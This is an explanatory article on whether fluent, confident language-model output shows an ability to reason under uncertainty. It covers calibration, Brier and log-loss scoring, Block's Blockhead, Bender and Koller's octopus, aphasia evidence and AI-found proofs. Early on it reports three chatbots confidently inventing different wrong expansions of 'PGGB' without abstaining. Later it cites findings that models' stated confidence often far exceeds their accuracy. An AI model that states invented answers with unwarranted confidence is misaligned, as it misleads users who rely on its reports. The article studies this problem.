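# Fluency and intelligence in language models: does confident text show an ability to reason under uncertainty?

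## What fluency, confidence and reasoning under uncertainty mean

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on them. Their output is fluent, which here means that it is grammatical and coherent and reads as if a competent person wrote it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether producing such text requires, or at least suggests, an ability to weigh evidence and act sensibly when the answer is unknown.

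Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT said the letters could mean different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials are not PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and they were all different, which suggests invention more than a shared mistake in the sources. None of the chatbots abstained (declined to answer) or asked where the user had seen the letters.

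### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". To write, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities always sum to one, so there is always a next token to draw, whether or not the training text held anything about the matter at hand. After "PGGB stands for", a word beginning with P is a good bet even for a system with no information about PGGB, and after that a word beginning with G. "I don't know" is a possible continuation too, but only one among many.

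The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions, first with selected examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training pushes models towards hallucination and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

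A reasoning model has extra training to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its final answer. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without the extra training answered "sugar cube" and made every line fit, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. Nothing in the grammar or manner of this answer shows that it is wrong. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

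Whether "reasoning" is the right word for this process is disputed. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) put it in quotation marks in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, and point out that the reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, not the validity of the steps behind it. The term "reasoning model" is best read as the name of a training method.

### Three abilities

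In the psychology of decision-making, "reasoning under uncertainty" means forming judgments and choosing among alternatives with incomplete knowledge of the outcomes and their probabilities. It requires three abilities that researchers can test separately: holding probabilities that fit the available evidence, revising them as new evidence arrives, and choosing what to do by how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the third by comparing an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. An 80% chance of being right may be enough for the acronym but far too low for the elevator. All three abilities show in behaviour, so researchers can test them without deciding what to call the process inside the model.

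The rule for revising a probability is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability before the evidence, called the prior, and P(H | E) is the probability after it, called the posterior. For example, a disease might affect 1% of people, and a test might detect 90% of cases but also give a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of those test positive. So a person with a positive result has a 90 in 585 chance of being ill, or about 15%. The sentence "the test catches nine cases in ten, so you very probably have the disease" is fluent but badly wrong. If the person then tests positive on a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first, the 15% becomes the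 new prior and the posterior rises to about 77%.

Deciding what to do about a 15% chance of disease also requires weighing the harm of each possible mistake. Suppose missing the disease is ten times as bad as sending a healthy person for an unnecessary scan. Skipping the scan then has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for ordering it, so the scan is the better choice even though the person is probably healthy. If the choice is instead whether to operate, and the operation harms a healthy person as much as a missed diagnosis harms a sick one, then not operating is better at the same 15%. A system could estimate the probability correctly and still make the same recommendation in both cases.

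### Scoring probabilities

A single probability is hard to mark as right or wrong. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a day that stays dry has not necessarily made a mistake. Over many forecasts, though, two kinds of error show up.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages those differences, giving fuller bins more weight. An error of zero means perfect calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve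 (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well between its right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the standard example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that is right on 60 of 100 questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which 40 answers to distrust. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with weak discrimination, which had an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

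A scoring rule puts both qualities into one number. The best known goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by issuing something other than what they believed. For questions with two outcomes the modern form is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

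where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened (here, if the answer was right) and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier's own version summed over every possible outcome and so ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure for a two-way question.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that she actually holds, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecaster's true probability is q and she reports p, her expected penalty is

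q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. Squaring the error matters. If the penalty were the absolute error, someone who is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.48 by saying so and only 0.40 by claiming certainty, so the rule would reward overstating confidence.

The table applies these measures to four invented models, each of which answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

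| Confidence the model reports | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on fifty questions (45 right), 30% on the other fifty (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 100% on every question | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The confidence scores in the last row separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could use them, but a reader who took them at face value would be misled almost as badly as by the model that always claims certainty. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee good answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

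### Four things called confidence

With a human forecaster there is one number to score. A language model offers several candidates, and the literature calls all of them confidence.

Readers first encounter confidence in the tone of the prose. Researchers measure it by having a judge, often another language model, rate how assertive a passage sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which "This is certainly the case" rates higher than "This might be the case". Tone can be purely a matter of genre. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "not sure" in the output of small models, including GPT-2, in three languages. The Japanese models were trained on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, and they hedged in under 1% of samples, whether the subject was familiar or impossible.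 Models of that size are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the result shows that a system can learn an assured tone from its training text without any confidence in the facts behind it.

Token confidence is the probability that a model's output distribution gives to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Token confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer by asking for a best guess and its probability. In free-form answers,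 a model may also split its probability among several wordings of the same fact. For these, researchers often sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy.

Stated confidence is the text a model generates when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right, and nothing guarantees that it matches the token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Part of the reason is that many models give nearly the same high number every time, whatever the token probabilities are. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average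 stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, is small and got only 16% of the questions right. The gap also varies with language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test in African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token confidence, while in English the two errors were practically the same.

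The last of these is willingness to act on an answer, meaning whether the model gives it to the user, withholds it or looks for more information. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured this together with stated and token confidence. A model first answered a question and, separately, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either pass it on to a (fictitious) user or reply "I don't know". The first stage did not mention the second, so the later choice could not affect the rating.

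Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well each kind of confidence predicted the correctness of the answer and the later decision. Across eight models, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token confidence showed no reliable gap. In the four models without reasoning, Kumaran also statistically removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token confidence. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In these models, "I am 90% sure" seems closer to a prediction that the answer will stand than to a claim that nine in ten such answers are right.

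Two findings weaken that reading. In the reasoning models, stated confidence identified right answers better than token confidence did in four of seven comparisons, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its long chain of steps and the probability of the final token captures little of it. Token confidence is also an unreliable measure in ordinary models. In Kim and Kang's experiment, its AUROC for the same answers rose from 0.57 to 0.76 when the prompt changed, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so which measure did better depended on where the researchers measured token confidence. It is well established that the senses of confidence can differ, but not which one should count as the model's real uncertainty.

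Even when a model's decision to answer follows its stated confidence, that decision may not be sensible. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed models' stated confidence or whether they chose to answer.

### What "implies" could mean

People who say that fluency implies reasoning and people who deny it are often making claims of different strength. Writers on Alan Turing's 1950 test distinguished these claims long before chatbots. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence from two weaker claims, that passing guarantees intelligence given the physical world as it is and that passing makes intelligence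 more probable.

If the claim is a logical one, a fluent system without reasoning is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The standard counterexample is Blockhead, a creature imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. It would converse flawlessly, but only by looking up suitable responses in a huge table that covers every possible course of events. Some philosophers reply that Blockhead is not truly possible, or that it would have some intelligence, but few argue that conversation in general logically requires reasoning, and fluency requires much less than a lifetime of faultless conversation.

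A more practical claim is that nothing could reach this level of fluency in practice without reasoning. Blockhead does not refute this claim, because nobody could build it. By one calculation, a table for just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, observes that philosophers widely reject the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full version, only "orneriness" would keep people from calling it intelligent. But as the encyclopedia points out, ruling out the lookup table does not rule out every other way of imitating a thinker. Language models are plainly not lookup tables of that kind, so the argument depends on what compressing so much text into a predictor might require.

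The most modest claim is that fluency is evidence of reasoning, and Bayes' theorem can be used to work out how strong that evidence is. The strength depends on the ratio between the probability that a system which can reason under uncertainty would write this well and the probability that a system which can't would do so. When only people wrote fluent prose, the ratio was enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of systems with the ability write fluently, and so do 90% of systems without it. Someone who starts at even odds that a system has the ability should then move only to 51% after seeing that it writes fluently. Turing's interrogator can get better evidence by choosing the questions, for example by asking about PGGB and seeing whether the respondent admits ignorance.

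The ratio also depends on which claim the evidence is meant to support. Fluent prose may be evidence that a system has learned a great deal about language, and perhaps about the world, without being evidence that a given answer has any grounds. If a chatbot writes its right and wrong answers equally well, the ratio is exactly one, and a reader who finds an answer well written should be no surer that it is right than before.

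## The view that fluency and thought are separate abilities

The philosophical case for separating fluency from thought predates fluent machines. Its central example, a lookup table that others call Blockhead, comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being clever. To refute the definition, he needed one example of something that had this capacity but was not intelligent.

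Block imagined a team of programmers with a very large grant. They list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and only so many can be typed in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies are always sensible, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of everything it types, including any clever puns.

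Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block argues that performance is misleading to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence, so whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He grants that Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent, and rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as reading replies off a list.

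Block's argument refutes only the logical reading of "fluency implies reasoning", which is all he intended. He answered the objection that nobody could build such a machine by saying that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The argument does not refute the practical claim or the claim about evidence, and Block accepts that we normally judge whether a system is intelligent by what it can do. But he points out that anyone who excludes his machine because its search would be unmanageably large is judging it by how it works inside, which concedes his main point.

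A much cruder machine was actually built in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might reply with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled anyone who tested its limits, so it is a counterexample to the practical claim only if a few minutes of plausible conversation count as fluency.

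### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) base their case against language models on how the models learn. Form is the text or sound itself, and *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A system that learns only to predict strings of text gets the forms but never the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it processes.

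*The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells the thought experiment that made the paper famous. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

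Bender and Koller's bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what systems trained on text can do. People have written a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies, and a current chatbot can offer practical advice on all of them. The argument doesn't strictly depend on the prediction, because it concerns whether the replies mean anything to the octopus, not whether they are useful. But it covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, such as base models. Chatbots are also shaped by rewards in post-training, which depend on something besides form. A defender can call this a thin connection to the world, but that makes it a question of degree, and the argument can no longer rule out understanding a priori.

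Reasoning under uncertainty also may not require meaning in this sense. A weather-forecasting program has no communicative intent, but its probabilities can still match how often it rains. A language model could likewise lack communicative intent and still hold sensible probabilities and revise them correctly.

Bender's position has not softened since. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classifies language models as "synthetic media generating machines" and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. That is a fair criticism of the term and a good reason to ask about abilities one at a time.

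### Evidence from the brain

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) divide language into two abilities. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people intend. Fluency depends mostly on formal competence, although keeping a long passage coherent also takes some functional competence. They found that models at the time were surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional tasks.

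The distinction rests on findings about people. Aphasia, often caused by a stroke, can destroy much of a person's ability to produce or understand sentences. In its review of the debate, *Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that some people with aphasia can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and reason about what others are thinking. Brain imaging of healthy people shows a network of regions that responds when they read or hear sentences but hardly responds when they do arithmetic or work through a logic problem. The parts of the brain that handle sentences therefore do not seem to do most of the reasoning.

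The aphasia findings show that thought can survive the loss of fluency. The claim at issue here is that fluency can exist without thought, and a patient who reasons but can't speak is not an example of that. The imaging supports this claim a little more, since abilities that use different brain networks could in principle exist separately. But the people scanned had both abilities, and the scans do not show that the language network could keep up a coherent conversation by itself.

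*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that even if adults use different mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately in childhood. It also points out that language may influence many kinds of thinking beyond the reasoning tasks researchers give to people with aphasia. Judging how sure to be could be one of them, since logic puzzles and musical composition do not test whether patients know which of their answers to doubt.

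The inference from brains to models is weaker still. Evolution and childhood gave the human brain separate mechanisms for language and reasoning. A language model starts as a network with no such history and learns by adjusting its connections to predict text. It could end up with separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, one mechanism for both, or a mechanism for language alone. Mahowald and colleagues do not claim that evidence from the brain settles this. They suggest that a model which used language as people do would have to master both kinds of competence, and that it might need to develop specialised mechanisms. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) proposes that if the two are entangled in today's models, developers may need new architectures or training procedures to separate them. This proposal concerns how to build better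 reasoners, and it is compatible with existing models reasoning fairly well.

The brain evidence weakens the common inference from fluency to reasoning ability. People naturally make this inference because most fluent people can also reason. But if the two abilities depend on different machinery even in humans, the fact that people usually have both is poor evidence that a system built differently will too.

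### Imitating judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold a stronger version of the view. They write that models automate "not cognition but language", and that making models bigger does not turn language into cognition. They list seven points at which human and machine judgment diverge: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, is the most relevant to reasoning under uncertainty. At the stage where people check for errors and adjust their confidence, they find only "forced confidence and hallucination" in a model.

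They treat text generation as a walk on a graph whose points are tokens, so each answer is one path. Different sampling methods change how far the path strays from the most probable tokens, but none adds a test for truth. They write that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". Ungrounded text is therefore the normal output, and the model gets facts right when its probabilities happen to match them.

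This accurately describes sampling, but sampling is only the last step. A person dictating a letter also moves from word to word along one of many possible paths, and we can't tell from that description whether she is thinking. The graph doesn't show how the system arrives at the probabilities, which is what matters. The system might count which words usually go together, or it might work out the answer. Block thought that this kind of difference decides whether a system is intelligent.

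Researchers can also test the claim about true and false continuations. If a model gave both the same probabilities, its token confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token confidence did better than chance, although the signal was sometimes weak and was easy to disturb. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that a probability can correlate with truth without being an assessment of it. But the strength of the correlation matters more than that distinction to someone deciding how far to trust an answer.

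Quattrociocchi's group also has experimental evidence. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1) label 2,302 news outlets as reliable or unreliable and give keywords to explain each label. The models saw text from each outlet's homepage, mainly headlines and descriptions, but were given no examples or definition of reliability. Loru and colleagues compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, two organisations that assess outlets against set criteria such as factual accuracy.

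| Experts' rating of the outlet | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Unreliable (NewsGuard) | Agreed in 85% to 97% of cases |
| Reliable (NewsGuard) | Agreed less often; GPT-4o mini labelled 33% unreliable |
| High or low credibility (Media Bias Fact Check) | Agreed in over 90% of cases |
| Medium credibility (Media Bias Fact Check) | GPT-4o mini labelled 75% unreliable, Llama 66%, Gemini about half |

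The models came close to the experts on clear cases, but all three rejected right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable substantially more often than other reliable outlets. The keywords "neutral tone" and "local news" went with reliable outlets, while "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" went with unreliable ones, which suggests that the models were reacting to wording.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six models and to human participants who followed the same procedure. Quattrociocchi reports in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that the 50 participants justified their ratings with outside facts, earlier events and experience, whereas the models' justifications reflected which words tend to occur together. The group calls the resulting danger "epistemia", a state in which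 readers mistake plausible wording for knowledge.

These results are weaker evidence about judgment than they first appear. A person rating a familiar newspaper can recall its record, while a model given a homepage can use its wording, and sensational wording is a reasonable sign of an unreliable outlet. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that a homepage may not reveal an outlet's policy on corrections, which NewsGuard takes into account. The keywords are also text generated by the same model, and may not describe how it chose the label (people's explanations of their own judgments have a similar weakness). The three-model experiment allowed only two labels, so a model had no way to express uncertainty about a medium-credibility outlet. The experiment tested agreement with experts but did not test calibration.

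*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* concludes that models "may rely on lexical associations". The magazine article makes the much stronger claim that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and cannot form or revise beliefs, but ratings of news outlets can't establish this.

### New mathematics

In 2026, models repeatedly solved problems whose solutions were not in any existing text. This would be hard to explain if they only reproduced patterns from it.

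One example is the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, and another that achieves exact proportion by making random choices. For decades, nobody could achieve exact proportion without randomness. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), published on 23 November, presents a method that does so. The researchers' account, quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), says the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them. Aaronson's wife,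 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a central conjecture about how hard certain formulas are to compute, on the same day. Three days earlier, news came that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) makes ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive label that critics gave language models in 2021.

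These results are hard to dismiss by Block's own standard. His machine gets no credit for its pun because a programmer thought of it first, but nobody had already thought of the spanning-tree algorithm. The models arguably recombined known techniques, as human mathematicians also do. Aaronson notes, for example, that both proofs of VP≠VNP end in diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book", after a highly nontrivial step that compresses the problem.

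The models must have proposed steps with a fair chance of working. They could not plausibly have written mathematical prose more or less at random until something passed a check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, as the number of conversations does in Block's list, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, some of them very badly written. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which Moshkovitz had long been working towards. A computer had checked the proof using Lean, but Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. A model that writes this badly but proves the theorem resembles a patient with aphasia who can still solve logic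 puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues were right that fluency and thought can exist separately, but the claim that models have only fluency is no longer tenable.

### Questions without a checker

Someone who thinks fluency and thought are separate can accept all of this and still point out that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check a proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They are running evaluations in which AI agents attempt long, messy tasks, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. That may change when they repeat the exercise with better models, as they plan to do. Aaronson (2026) is far more impressed by current systems, but he makes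 a similar qualification in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, where he writes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge".

Checking helps in training because developers can reward a model for right answers on a huge scale without asking a human about each one. It also helps when the model is used. A model whose proofs were wrong 99 times in 100 would still be a valuable source of theorems if a checker discarded the failures. But someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gets one answer and has no checker for it.

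Even in mathematics, AI results appear less reliable without a formal checker. On 20 November, Aaronson wrote that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had needed retraction. The retracted results must have looked convincing to somebody. Humans also produce convincing arguments that are wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be fallacious. AI settled the conjecture seven years later.

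Verifiable and open-ended tasks don't correspond exactly to certain and uncertain questions. A research paper is open-ended partly for reasons other than uncertainty, since reviewers can reject it because its topic is dull. Forecasts are uncertain, but a scoring rule can grade hundreds of them once the outcomes are known. Uncertain questions are difficult because no one can check the answer at the time they have to decide whether to rely on it.

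Aaronson's post about VP≠VNP contains a question of each kind. A colleague asked him whether the new proof made him more confident of P≠NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. His confidence had fallen from 97% to 95% after the AI companies refuted a related conjecture, and he now raised it to 96%. By Bayes' theorem, moving from 95% to 96% means treating the new proof as about 1.26 times as probable if P≠NP is true as if it is false. A computer can check every line of the proof, but there is no such check on the 1.26. A model that can find the proof might or might not be good at choosing that number.

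Finding a proof takes some judgment under uncertainty, because the system has to choose an approach before it knows whether any will work. The results of 2026 suggest that models do this well. But this skill applies to steps in a formal problem, where a bad guess wastes only computing time. It may not carry over to estimating how likely a half-remembered fact is to be right, or to withholding an answer when a mistake could hurt someone. The remaining view is narrower than Quattrociocchi's version but still important. Models can reason, and some do it better than nearly all humans in mathematics, but neither that ability nor their fluent prose shows that they are good at judging what they don't know.

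## The view that predicting text well requires inference

Working out the probabilities for the next token might take thought, even though drawing a token from them does not. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2023 that to predict the next token well, a system must "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the same month that a network which compresses text really well has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". His example was a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. A reader who can predict the name has presumably followed the clues. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural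 networks, similarly argued on the CBS programme 60 Minutes that October that a system has to understand the sentences to predict the next word accurately.

It is hard to test whether a model understands text. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever said more modestly that a good predictor can't see the future but can narrow down the possibilities. Narrowing down possibilities from evidence is inference, and this part of the claim can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

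### The training loss as a scoring rule

In pre-training, the model's penalty at each step, or loss, depends only on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ p

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token that had a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6. (Many papers use natural logarithms and a unit called the nat, which is 1.44 bits.)

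Like the Brier score, this loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose the possible next tokens have true probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and the model reports p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected loss is

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log (qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from assigning the wrong probabilities. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, this term is never negative, and it is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ.

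For example, suppose a phrase continues with "rain" 80% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.72 bits. At 0.5 the expected loss is 1 bit, and at 0.99 it is 1.34 bits, so the overconfident prediction has a higher expected loss than the underconfident one in this case.

The true probability of the next token depends on where the text comes from, and the model usually can't observe that directly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, write out what follows. If the source has some hidden feature θ that varies from one text to the next, the predictor with the lowest expected loss reports

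p(next | context) = Σ p(next | θ, context) × p(θ | context)

summed over the possible values of θ. The weights p(θ | context) are the posterior probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives for the hidden feature.

### Two coins

Suppose a source has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. It picks one at random, flips it repeatedly and writes down H or T. A predictor sees only the letters. After two heads, the probability that the source picked the biased coin is

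0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5²) = 0.405 / 0.53 = 0.76

and the best forecast of another head is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.81.

| Letters so far | Probability of the biased coin | Best forecast of H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| H | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| HH | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| HHH | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HHT | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The text in this example never mentions a coin, but the best forecast is always 0.5 plus 0.4 times the posterior, so anyone with the forecast can calculate the posterior. A predictor that ignored the letters and always forecast 0.70 would lose an average of 0.04 extra bits on the flip after two heads. Pre-training repeats this kind of penalty over trillions of tokens.

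The predictor doesn't have to apply Bayes' theorem, though. A program that kept counts of heads and tails, which contain everything relevant, and looked up the forecast in a table would do just as well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as extracting "predictive sufficient statistics" from earlier tokens, meaning a summary of the past that is enough for forecasting. The argument determines what information an optimal predictor must keep but not what form it takes.

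### Tests on small models

The first of the main tests examined in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that this ability comes from inferring what kind of document a text belongs to. Biographies tend to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early predicts the rest of it better. A model can use the same kind of inference to identify what the examples in a prompt have in common.

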